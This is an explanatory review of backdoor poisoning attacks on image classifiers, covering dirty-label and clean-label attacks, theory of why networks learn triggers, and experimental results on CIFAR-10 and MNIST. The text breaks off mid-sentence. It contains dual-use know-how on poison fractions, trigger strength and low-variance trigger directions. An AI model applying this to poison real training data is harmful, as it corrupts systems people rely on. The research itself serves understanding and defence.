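# When a backdoor trigger learned from some images works on others

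## What does it mean for a backdoor trigger to generalise?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class, such as "dog" or "airplane", from a fixed list. A backdoor attack corrupts the classifier during training, usually by tampering with a small share of the training pictures. The corrupted classifier behaves normally on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it outputs a class the attacker chose in advance. A trigger present on a few hundred training pictures may work on thousands of new ones, including pictures of quite different things. This is called trigger generalisation, and only some triggers do it.

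### Training, poisoning and the attacker's two goals

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in an image's pixel values and outputs a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training fits the parameters to a large set of images labelled with their correct classes. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Nobody specifies what a dog looks like, so any regularity in the pixels that lowers the loss can end up in the parameters, even if a person would consider it irrelevant. The developer then measures accuracy on test images not used in training.

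Data poisoning exploits this dependence on the training set. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "poisoning" for any attack at the training stage and dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Many early attacks made a model worse overall, so that a spam filter, for example, began to block legitimate mail. Measuring a model's ordinary accuracy reveals this damage, so a backdoor attacker wants to leave that accuracy unchanged.

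The attacker therefore has two goals, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out when they introduced the attack. The model must stay accurate on clean images, because a user who tests it and finds it poor will throw it away. And it must give the attacker's output on images that carry the trigger. Write F(x) for the class that the model outputs on image x, y for the true class of x, T(x) for the same image with the trigger added, and t for the target class, the one the attacker wants. Two probabilities over fresh test images then measure the two goals:

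- clean accuracy = Pr[ F(x) = y ]
- attack success rate = Pr[ F(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

The condition at the end of the second line excludes images that already belong to the target class. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) defines the rate this way, but *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts images of every class. The choice matters most when an attack is failing. For example, suppose a classifier with ten equally common classes is right 92% of the time and ignores the trigger completely. If its mistakes fall evenly over the wrong classes, its attack success rate is about 1% with the target class excluded and about 10% with it included, and the 10% could be mistaken for the effect of a weak backdoor.

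### Where the attack came from

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads one already trained. Their first experiments used handwritten digits, with either a single bright pixel or a small group of bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested the single pixel on all 90 pairs of a true digit and a different target digit. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, and the backdoored networks gave the attacker's digit on at least 99.91% of triggered images. Each trial used images of only one source digit, so this rate does not include images that already showed the target digit. They then turned to US traffic signs, where a sticker the size of a Post-it note made a network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also put a real yellow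 Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The attacker in that work controls the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), published four months later, assumes a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know the model, can't see the training data, and can only add a few images to it. In face recognition experiments, about 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000, less than 0.01%, were enough for a success rate above 90% on images carrying the trigger. This version of the threat is the one that matters for anyone who collects training images from the public. It also leaves open how widely the trigger will work, because the attacker can no longer steer the training to make it work.

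Both attacks put false labels on the poisoned images, which makes them easier to detect. Anyone who checks a picture of a dog labelled "airplane" will see that the label is wrong. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019, first circulated in 2018) showed that finding such images takes little checking. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a second classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the full set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were plainly mislabelled. So they asked whether a backdoor could work without false labels.

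### One pattern, two ways of labelling

Researchers split attacks into two families over that question, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still uses them. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker poisons images from other classes and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons images from the target class and keeps their true label.

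The difference is easy to count in CIFAR-10. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 in each class, and the test set has 10,000. Suppose the trigger is a black-and-white square of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner, a standard choice in experiments. It covers nine of the 1,024 pixels and hides almost nothing of the host image, the picture to which the attacker adds it. Suppose also that the target class is "airplane" and that the poison fraction p, the share of all training images that carry the trigger, is 1%. The attacker then replaces 500 clean training images with versions that carry the trigger.

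| | Dirty-label attack | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the 500 images show | Dogs, ships, frogs and other non-airplanes | Airplanes |
| Their label | "Airplane" (false) | "Airplane" (true) |
| Share of the whole training set | 1% | 1% |
| Share of all images labelled "airplane" | 500 of 5,500, about 9% | 500 of 5,000, 10% |
| Non-airplanes carrying the trigger | 500 | None |

The same attack can be reported as poisoning 1% of the training set or 10% of the target class, and papers differ in which figure they give. Turner and colleagues give the share of the target class, so their "6%" means 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. Yu and colleagues also give the share of the class. As a share of the whole training set, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 10%, because at 10% every image in the target class carries the pattern.

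*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports a dirty-label, BadNets-style attack on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the whole training set poisoned. Clean accuracy was 92.35% and attack success was 89.52%. When attack success is this high, including or excluding the target class changes it by only about a point. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports 93.65% accuracy for the same type of network after normal training, so a user who saw only the backdoored network's clean accuracy would have little reason to worry.

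According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned images, but they are the more realistic threat because the people who supply data often don't control the labels. Turner and colleagues needed only 75 images, 0.15% of the training set, to create a working backdoor when they added a pattern to images from other classes and relabelled them. When they put the same pattern on correctly labelled images and changed nothing else, even 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, achieved more than 50% success for only one of the ten possible target classes.

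Some attackers want the trigger to work on every image, while others want it to work only on images whose true class is a chosen one, called the source class. The stop sign attack in *BadNets* has the narrower aim. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, also distinguishes the two aims. A trigger that works on new stop signs but on no other images may have generalised as far as the attacker needs. Most of the CIFAR-10 results concern the broader aim, which requires the trigger to generalise across classes.

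### Three things called transfer

Researchers use "transfer" and "generalisation" for several different things a backdoor might do, and results about one do not show whether another holds. Chen and colleagues illustrate their attack with a face recognition system whose trigger is a particular pair of reading glasses. The system recognises different people as the target person when they wear that pair, but not when they wear another pair.

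The different faces are an example of transfer to new images, where the trigger stays the same and the host image changes. What follows is mainly about this kind of transfer. The different glasses are an example of transfer to altered triggers, where the pattern itself changes between training and use, either deliberately or by chance. This also matters in practice, because cameras, cropping or compression are likely to alter the trigger before it reaches the model.

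Small changes to the corner square can make it much less effective. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with a black-and-grey square of 3 by 3 pixels and then moved the square on the test images. A shift of two or three pixels cut the attack success rate, measured without target-class images, from 100% to below 50%. Dimming the grey pixels also lowered the rate, but brightening them did not. An earlier version of *BackdoorBench* (2024) tried larger moves. On CIFAR-10, networks that had learned the trigger in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so it is hard to draw a general rule from it.

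In that benchmark, "trigger generalization" refers only to altered triggers. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) use the phrase in much the same way in *Lilith*, and complain that most studies either test only the exact pattern from training or allow only a few fixed kinds of change, such as size and opacity. They propose measuring the trigger generalisation gap, which is the success rate of the original trigger minus the average success rate of a family of triggers absent from training, or zero if the altered triggers do better. They too leave out the target class. For the square that Li and colleagues moved by two or three pixels, the gap would be more than 50 percentage points. A backdoor can therefore work on nearly every new image but fail when its trigger shifts slightly.

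This report covers what happens inside a single trained model. It leaves out transfer between models, which can mean two things, each with its own literature. One is whether a backdoor still works after the model is retrained for a new task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of US signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the old trigger. The other is whether poisoned data that an attacker prepares using one model will work on a different one.

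### What low training error leaves open

In a dirty-label attack, we can expect the trigger to work on new images partly because they are of the same kind as the poisoned ones. The 500 poisoned images in the example show dogs, ships and frogs with the corner square and the label "airplane", and the attacker later adds the same square to other dogs, ships and frogs. This similarity is also the usual reason for expecting a network to do as well on test images as on training images. The network could in principle memorise the 500 images one by one and learn nothing about the square, but that becomes unlikely with enough varied examples.

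In the clean-label case, every training image with the square on it shows an airplane. When the attacker adds the square to a dog, the result is a combination that never appeared in training under any label. Yu and colleagues point out that training pushes the network to label triggered images of the target class correctly, but doesn't require it to label a triggered dog as an airplane.

In the clean-label attack, two simple rules fit the training data equally well. The first labels any image with the corner square an airplane and classifies every other image by its content. The second classifies every image by its content and ignores the square. Both are right on all 50,000 training images, but they disagree about a dog with the square, which the first labels an airplane and the second labels a dog. More data of the same sort would not distinguish the rules, because another million airplanes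 with the square would fit both. In the dirty-label attack, the second rule gets all 500 poisoned images wrong, so moving away from it would reduce the training error.

Real networks seldom follow either rule exactly. They add up evidence, so the square can raise a network's score for airplane while the dog's ears and muzzle, its class features, still outweigh it. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on how much weight the square gained in training and how strongly the dog's features count against it. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the trigger, low training loss carries over to other classes. Without such conditions, the training error can't determine whether the trigger will work on those classes. Something else has to favour the rule that uses the square, most likely the way a network learns a small pattern that many of its training images share.

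## Why does a network learn a small pattern shared by a few images?

In the running example, only 1% of the training images carry the corner square, and the network has 49,500 others to fit. Li and Liu explain why it learns the square anyway by following how the weights of a small network change as it trains on poisoned data. In their explanation, the network learns the trigger because it is exactly the same in every poisoned image, while the features that make a dog recognisable vary from one photograph to the next. They analyse only the dirty-label attack.

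### A simplified image and network

Li and Liu replace photographs with a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. There are two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each image is a row of patches, and each patch is a vector of d numbers. One patch holds the class feature, a vector u drawn at random from K possible ones, with a plus or minus sign that matches the label. K is roughly the number of different features that can identify a class, such as a wing in one picture and a tail fin in another. A second patch holds strong random noise, and the rest hold weaker noise. To poison an image from the non-target class, the attacker replaces one of the weak-noise patches with the trigger vector v and changes the label. The training set has n images, of which n_po are poisoned.

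The network has two layers. The first has several channels, each with a weight vector w. Each channel computes the inner product ⟨w, patch⟩ for every patch, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The network cubes these inner products (above 1, it uses a linear function instead), adds up the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The weights start out random and small, with a spread of σ₀.

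### Why the trigger adds up and the noise does not

Each step of gradient descent changes w by an average over the training images. Leaving out constants, the change is

- (1/n) × the sum, over every patch x of every image, of: label × error weight × ⟨w, x⟩² × x

An image's error weight measures how far the network is from fitting that image. At the start of training, the outputs are all close to zero, so the weight is about 1/2 for every image, whether its label is true or false. Later, the weight shrinks for images the network already fits.

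The last factor is x itself, so each patch moves w along its own direction, and the sum splits into three parts, one each for features, the trigger and noise. The clean images that contain a feature u, about (n − n_po)/K in all, contribute along u. Images of class −1 contain −u, but their label is also negative, so both classes move w the same way. All n_po poisoned images contribute along the trigger v, because they share both v and the label. The noise is different in every image, and random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular, so only one image contributes along any noise patch.

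With n = 50,000 training images, n_po = 500 poisoned images and K = 10 classes, each feature gets contributions from 4,950 clean images, the trigger from 500 and each noise patch from one. Adding 500 identical vectors gives a vector 500 times as long, while adding 500 random vectors of equal length gives one only about 22 times as long. Clean accuracy hardly suffers because only about 50 poisoned images contain any given feature with the wrong label, compared with 4,950 clean images that have it with the right one.

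### How long each pattern takes to learn

On these counts, the features seem bound to come first. But the time to learn a pattern also depends on its length, written ‖u‖ or ‖v‖, which for a trigger means how strongly it changes the image. Let g = ⟨w, u⟩ be one channel's response to a feature. If we ignore noise and constants, g grows at the rate

- g′ ≈ ((n − n_po) / (nK)) × ‖u‖² × g²

Because of the g², a response that is already large grows faster. The solution is g(t) = g(0) / (1 − t/T), where T is 1 divided by g(0) and by everything that multiplies g² in the rate. It holds until g is about 1, when the network has learned the feature. The random starting weights give g(0) ≈ σ₀‖u‖, which leads to the learning time for a feature. The same steps with n_po/n in place of (n − n_po)/(nK) give the time for the trigger:

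- T_u ≈ nK / ((n − n_po) σ₀ ‖u‖³)
- T_v ≈ n / (n_po σ₀ ‖v‖³)

This kind of growth starts slowly and then speeds up sharply. Halfway to T, the response has only doubled, and at 90% of T it is ten times its starting value. So if the trigger takes half as long to learn as the features, the response to the features has only doubled by the time the network has learned the trigger.

The length ‖v‖ enters as a cube. Two factors come from the gradient, and the third comes from the start of training, when a longer vector has a larger inner product with the random weights. The exponent also depends on the choice to cube the inner products. If the network raised them to a higher power q, the same calculation would give ‖v‖ to the power q, so we shouldn't expect exactly a cube in a real network.

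The network learns the trigger first when T_v is much smaller than T_u. If n_po is a small part of n, this means

- (‖v‖ / ‖u‖)³ ≫ n / (n_po K)

For 500 poisoned images out of 50,000, the right-hand side is 100/K. The table shows the length ratio at which the two times are equal.

| Number of features K | Images that share each feature | Break-even ratio ‖v‖/‖u‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 4.6 |
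| 10 | 5,000 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 500 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 |

With K = 100, each feature appears in 500 images, the same number as the trigger, so the break-even ratio of their lengths is 1. A shared trigger is therefore relatively easier to learn when the images are more varied, because each genuine feature appears in fewer of them. The calculation drops constants, so we can expect the network to learn the trigger first only when the ratio is well above break-even.

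This prediction is hard to check because nobody knows how to count K for real photographs, and Li and Liu's experiments don't vary it.

### What the theorem requires

Learning the trigger early isn't enough for an attack. The trigger must also outweigh the class features when both are present, and it must keep doing so as training continues. Li and Liu's main theorem covers this, and it puts back the noise that the calculation above left out. It assumes that:

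- the features and the trigger are all perpendicular to one another, and every feature has length 1;
- the number of poisoned images is not negligible but is a vanishing share of n;
- the trigger is at least about as long as a feature, and at most about as long as the strong noise patch;
- the patches have very many entries compared with the number of images, patches and features.

If n_po‖v‖² is also much larger than n/K, then with high probability the attack succeeds from T_v onwards and clean accuracy is high from T_u onwards, where T_u is later than T_v. The error in both rates goes to zero as d grows. The trigger still dominates after the network has learned the features, partly because training on the falsely labelled images counteracts the features whenever they grow strong enough to outweigh the trigger. A companion theorem shows that the trigger does not affect the same network when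 it is trained on clean data.

The theorem's condition uses a square instead of the rough calculation's cube, so with K = 10 the trigger must be well over 3.2 times as long as a feature, rather than 2.2 times. This stricter condition makes the trigger's contribution to the gradient larger even without counting its head start.

The last assumption is far from any real data set. Taken literally, it makes d larger than the square of n, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 images, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The first assumption can be relaxed, but perhaps not by much. If a trigger resembles a feature, the many clean images with that feature also change the response to the trigger. For a trigger of the same length as a feature, with 1% of the set poisoned, the bound in Li and Liu's calculation keeps the inner product of the two below 0.01, on a scale where 1 means identical.

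Other theories reach related conclusions with different simplifications. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proves that, when a neuron can adapt its features, the poison itself creates a trigger detector. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows that attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength in the linear models it studies, so a stronger trigger is not always better.

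### Tests on digits and photographs

Li and Liu then trained real networks to distinguish 0s from 5s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. They used training sets of 2,000 to 10,000 images and poisoned 1% to 10% of the whole set.

With a BadNets-style patch on the digits, the attack success rate rose abruptly as the share of poisoned images increased. In a set of 4,000 images, it was 1% with 2% poisoned, 86% with 3% and 96% with 4%. Larger sets needed a smaller share. For sets of 4,000 to 10,000 images, the lowest tested share that gave more than 95% success was always between 160 and 200 poisoned images. In the set of 2,000, however, 200 poisoned images gave only 69% success. Clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout. The airplane and bird networks needed fewer poisoned images, and 100 in a set of 10,000 gave 98.7% success.

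The experiments also allow a rough check on the formula for T_v, because Li and Liu recorded how many epochs (passes through the training set) the attack needed for its success rate to stay above 95%. With 10,000 digit images, raising the share of poisoned images from 2% to 10% cut the time from 18 epochs to 9, while the formula predicts a fivefold drop. They also faded the trigger by mixing it with the patch underneath. The background of a digit image is black, so fading the trigger by half cuts its length about in half, and it should then take eight times as many epochs to learn. With 6,000 images and 10% poison, it took 25 epochs instead of 13. At a quarter of full strength, the attack failed, with 0.67% success after 80 epochs. More poison and a stronger trigger both speed up learning, as the theory predicts, but the effect is smaller than predicted, at least until the trigger becomes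 too weak to learn.

### Do networks really learn the trigger first?

Networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. Li and Liu found that, with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones over the first five epochs. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues had already compared nine attacks that each poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The loss on poisoned images fell faster in all nine, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs. Networks also tended to learn the more successful attacks faster.

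Wu and colleagues saw the same result in most of their tests, and learning was faster with more poison or a stronger trigger. The exception was the small BadNets patch, which the network learned more slowly than the clean images, although the attack worked well in the end. They suspect the cause is data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, for example by shifting or flipping them, each time the network sees them. This would fit the theory, because a patch that moves around or drops out of the picture is no longer the same vector every time, so its contributions add up less consistently. It would also explain the disagreement with *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, where the networks trained without augmentation and learned the BadNets patch quickly.

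Wu and colleagues also measured more directly how gradients from different images add up, using an attack that blends a faint second picture into the whole host image. For each weight in the network, they divided the square of the average gradient by the gradient's variance across images. The result is high when different images move the weight the same way. It was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poison fraction and trigger strength they tried, especially early in training. This supports Li and Liu's account, but it doesn't isolate the trigger as the cause, because the poisoned images also share a single label while the clean ones are spread over ten. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared label. They add that when only 0.1% of the training set is poisoned, the poisoned images' gradients still align, but there are too few of these images to dominate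 the updates.

### Spare capacity

All this assumes that the network has room for the trigger alongside its ordinary task. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) measure this room as memorisation capacity. For a family of classifiers and a two-class task, this is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, to which the family could give any labels while still classifying ordinary data perfectly. They prove that a dirty-label backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least one for the groups that the attacker's triggers can produce, and impossible if it is zero. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k different triggers at once.

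Linear classifiers give the clearest example. If inputs have d coordinates but ordinary data varies in only s directions, the capacity is at least d − s. For instance, a corner pixel that is black in every handwritten digit has the value zero, so the learner can give its weight any value without affecting the output on ordinary images. A few hundred falsely labelled digits with a bright corner will then determine that weight, because the clean data doesn't constrain it. Li and Liu's model has the same property because it assumes that the trigger is perpendicular to the features.

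The spare capacity can also be zero. If the data fills a solid convex region of the space, any shift in a linear boundary through the origin will misclassify some ordinary inputs, so there is no unused direction for a trigger. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and networks are much more flexible than linear rules, so a lack of spare capacity is unlikely to limit an attack on an image classifier.

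Manoj and Blum's result covers any learner that fits the poisoned training set perfectly. The attack's success then depends on the number of poisoned images, and their share of the set can be vanishingly small. But the number required grows with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. For a network with millions of parameters, the guarantee would require far more poisoned images than the few hundred that work in practice. The theorem shows that a network has the capacity to learn a backdoor, but we need something like Li and Liu's account of training to explain why so few images are enough.

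### Complexity, poison fraction and trigger size

Manoj and Blum also proved that a linear learner with a limit on the size of its weights can't fit the whole training set if it contains enough poisoned images with a small trigger. A restricted model may therefore learn the clean task and miss the backdoor. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues found this in experiments in *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021).

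They multiplied the loss on the poisoned images by a factor β, which they raised from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full weight). At each value, they measured the fitted classifier's loss on new images with the trigger. The faster this loss falls as β rises, the more easily the classifier learns the backdoor. For simple classifiers on two-class tasks, the loss fell faster with more poison, with a larger or more visible trigger, and with weaker regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights. The first two effects match the formula for T_v. The formula doesn't include regularisation, because Li and Liu's network has no such penalty, but the third effect fits the idea of spare capacity.

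The penalty on large weights matters because poisoning can make weights larger, as it did in a linear classifier that told 7s from 1s. The weights became especially large in the bottom right corner, where the trigger was. Some heavily regularised models classified clean images well and were mostly unaffected by the trigger.

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two sizes of a standard network, ResNet, on ten classes of photographs. Here the attack sends every class to a different one, so no test image already belongs to its target class. These are the attack success rates, with the poison fraction as a share of the whole training set:

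| Network and training time | 5% poison | 15% poison |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 epochs | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18, 50 epochs | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50, 10 epochs | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 80.7% | 95.1% |

The larger network learned the backdoor better in every case, and the difference was greatest when little of the training data was poisoned. Longer training also helped the networks learn the backdoor. Clean accuracy was between 95.7% and 98.9% and was higher in the larger network, so a developer choosing by clean accuracy would have picked the more vulnerable network.

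Their summary measure, the slope of the curve at β = 0, works less well for these networks. For ResNet-18 after 10 epochs, the finest estimate of the slope was 0.9955 with either amount of poison, even though the attack succeeded about twice as often with 15%. The slope seems to indicate that a large network will begin to learn a backdoor almost immediately, but not how well the trigger will eventually work.

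### What the network does with the rest of the image

Li and Liu's model treats the trigger and the class features as separate directions the network can learn side by side. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, 2025) looked for something similar in a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. They plotted the values in its last hidden layer, where images the network treats alike lie close together, and estimated how much information those values kept about the original image.

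With a BadNets patch, the poisoned images soon formed a cluster separate from the clean images of the target class. This cluster later split into smaller ones according to what the images showed. The network had learned the trigger early and then the content of the same images. Li and Liu noticed a similar separation in their airplane and bird networks, where triggered images and clean images of the target class got the same label but didn't cluster together.

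The order was different for WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole image. Its poisoned images stayed mixed with the clean ones early in training and separated only later. A warp changes each image's pixels differently, so there is no single vector v for the early gradients to build up, and Li and Liu's argument for fast learning doesn't apply directly.

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with 1% poison. For the BadNets patch, the hidden layer then carried much less information about the network's prediction on poisoned images, which they interpret as lower confidence. We would expect this if fewer copies of the trigger make it harder to learn. But the evidence is indirect. They had to add noise inside the network to make the information measurable, and two-dimensional plots of a hidden layer can exaggerate how separate the clusters are. The information measure also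 distinguished images with a BadNets patch from clean ones less clearly in VGG16, an older design, than in ResNet-18.

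## Does a stronger trigger always generalise better?

In Li and Liu's analysis, a longer trigger vector is quicker to learn, but a stronger trigger does not always make an attack more successful. The effect depends on whether the test trigger is strengthened along with the training trigger. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, by Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), uses the same trigger in training and testing, and concludes that a larger trigger makes a more successful attack. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, by Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, strengthens only the training trigger, and shows that attack success rises with strength up to a point and then falls.

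### Two classes as two clouds of points

Both papers use a Gaussian mixture, a standard simplified model of two classes. Flynn's group relies on it throughout. Wang's group needs it only for a result on the best direction and the required strength, and derives its main risk bounds under weaker assumptions about the data. An image is a vector x of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Images of one class scatter around a mean μ, and images of the other around −μ:

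- x = yμ + noise, where the noise has a normal distribution with covariance Σ

The covariance matrix Σ, which both classes share, describes how much images of the same class vary in each direction. This variation can be very uneven. In photographs, for example, overall brightness varies a lot, while the difference between two neighbouring pixels varies little.

The class signal S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either mean, in units of the spread within a class. The best possible classifier is right with probability Φ(S), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below S. Its accuracy is 84% for S = 1 and 93% for S = 1.5.

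The trigger adds αv to the image, where v is a vector of length 1 and α is the trigger strength. In a dirty-label attack on class −1, the poisoned images form a third cloud around αv − μ, labelled +1. Flynn's group assumes that v is almost perpendicular to μ, because two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions nearly always are.

### The same trigger in training and testing

In Wang and colleagues' model, the attacker picks each training image with probability p, whatever its class, then adds the trigger and assigns the target label. The triggered test images also come from every class, so images of the target class count. The theory measures risk, which is the average gap between the probability that the model outputs and the correct one. For a triggered image, the correct output is certainty in the target class. If the gap is a plain absolute difference, the upper bounds simplify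 to:

- risk on clean images ≤ (R + H) / (1 − p)
- risk on triggered images ≤ (R + H) / p

R is the model's risk on new data with the same mix of clean and poisoned images as the training set. H is the probability that a clean image lies more than α/4 from its class mean along the trigger's direction, using the larger value if the classes differ. R usually shrinks as the training set grows, but H depends only on the trigger and the clean data, so with enough data, how well the trigger generalises depends mainly on H.

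For example, suppose the images in a class have a standard deviation of 1 along the trigger's direction, and p is 5%. With α = 8, H is 4.6%, and H/p is 0.91. The bound is then almost useless, since the risk can't exceed 1. With α = 12, H is 0.27%, and H/p is 0.05.

The lower bounds have a similar form, with two positive constants c₁ and c₂:

- risk on clean images ≥ c₁pG − c₂R
- risk on triggered images ≥ c₁(1 − p)G − c₂R

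Here G is the lowest density of clean images in a small region one trigger's length from the class mean. If many clean images lie near the triggered ones, similar inputs have conflicting labels, and no learner can classify both correctly.

The result therefore depends on the poison fraction, the trigger's strength and direction, and the distribution of the clean data. A small poison fraction p weakens the guarantee for triggered images, and a large p weakens the one for clean images. If clean images become rarer with distance from their class mean, H and G shrink as α grows, so a stronger trigger improves both guarantees. The upper bounds also require the trigger to be at least four times as long as the gap between the class means, where the gap is measured along the trigger's direction. A trigger perpendicular to the gap always meets this condition.

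### Why the direction matters

For a trigger of fixed strength, H and G are smallest in the direction in which the density of clean images falls fastest. In a Gaussian cloud, this is the direction with the least variance. A shift of a given length along a thin direction takes an image further outside the cloud than the same shift along a wide one. (The published proof describes this direction as minimising ηᵀΣ⁻¹η, where η is the whole trigger vector, but it actually maximises that quantity.)

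Wang and colleagues also ask how strong the trigger must be for an attack to succeed. They call an attack successful if, as the number of training images n grows, the poisoned model's risks on clean and triggered images both shrink at least as fast as a clean model's risk. For Gaussian data, with p fixed and the trigger in the best direction, the trigger strength α must then grow in proportion to √(ln n). Going from 10,000 training images to a million therefore raises the required strength by only 22%.

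Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, object that this definition of success is loose because it allows the risk on triggered images to be any fixed multiple of the clean model's risk, however large. They also point out that the upper bound is weak when p is tiny. With one poisoned image, p is 1/n, so the bound multiplies R by n.

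### When a tiny trigger is enough

If clean images don't vary at all in some direction, H is zero for any trigger in that direction, however weak. The clean images are like points on a tabletop, and the triggered ones are like points slightly above it. The two groups never overlap, so a flexible enough learner can give them different labels. Wang and colleagues prove that any positive trigger strength then gives a successful attack by their definition, and they use this to explain triggers that people can't see. Real photographs probably come close to this condition, because neighbouring pixels are so alike that many directions have very little variance.

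A direction in which the clean data does not vary is an example of the spare capacity that Manoj and Blum describe for linear classifiers. They also showed that a random direction works if the clean data occupies few enough of the available dimensions, because most of a random vector then lies outside the space the data fills. Peinemann and colleagues add that a single poisoned image in a direction with no variance leaves a linear model's output on clean images unchanged, so no test on clean images could reveal the attack.

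The result for tiny triggers depends heavily on the assumption that the learner's risk falls as fast on the poisoned data as it would on clean data. This assumption is harder to satisfy for weaker triggers, because the model has to switch from one class to the other over a shorter distance. For example, a linear model needs a weight of about 1/α to detect a trigger of strength α, and a penalty on large weights discourages such weights. The theorem also applies only as n grows without limit, so it doesn't establish how many images a faint trigger would need.

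### Tests with matched triggers

Wang and colleagues first tested their theory on simulated points in two dimensions, with 100 training points and p = 20%. The class means were six units apart, and the variance was 3 along the line between them and 0.5 across it. The learner predicted each point's label from a weighted average of nearby points' labels. Over 20 repetitions, longer triggers gave lower error on both clean and triggered points, and error on triggered points was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the means. That fits the theory, but the perpendicular direction also had the least variance, so the test can't show whether the low variance helped or whether avoiding the direction that separates the classes was enough.

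They then trained ResNets on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 5% of the training set poisoned. The trigger was a uniform square in the lower right corner, and they varied its pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Pixel value | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
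| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

The MNIST results support the theory well. The corner of a digit image is normally black, so a brighter square is a stronger trigger, and both clean accuracy and attack success rose with brightness. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because pixel value is a poor measure of trigger strength for photographs. The square replaces the pixels beneath it, so even a nearly black square can be a large change to a photograph with a bright corner. The darkest squares may have done badly because ordinary photographs often have dark corners too.

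Another MNIST test varied the fraction of images poisoned, with the pixel value fixed at 5. Attack success rose from 41% when 0.1% of the set was poisoned to 98% when 5% was. Clean accuracy stayed at 98% even with half the set poisoned, but dropped to 42% with 99% poisoned.

Wang's group also compared four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10. WaNet and two adaptive attacks changed the low-variance dimensions of the data more, relative to their spread, than the BadNets patch did. Some effective triggers therefore use low-variance directions, but the comparison doesn't show that this is why they work.

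### Strengthening only the training trigger

An attacker may have less freedom at test time than in training. For example, a sticker on a stop sign is limited in size, while a poisoned training image can contain a much bolder version of the same pattern. Flynn and colleagues therefore fix the test strength α_test and vary the training strength α. They extend the analysis in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Flynn and Granziol, 2025), which assumed that the data varied equally in every direction and so could not show whether direction matters.

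The simplest case is a linear classifier with a weight vector θ, which gives each image the score θᵀx and predicts the class from its sign. Two inner products determine most of its behaviour. The class alignment h_μ = μᵀθ measures how strongly it uses the difference between the classes, and the trigger alignment h_v = vᵀθ measures how strongly it responds to the trigger. A triggered test image from class −1 has an average score of α_test·h_v − h_μ, and the attack works if the score is positive. If σ is the spread of the scores, then over images of the source class only:

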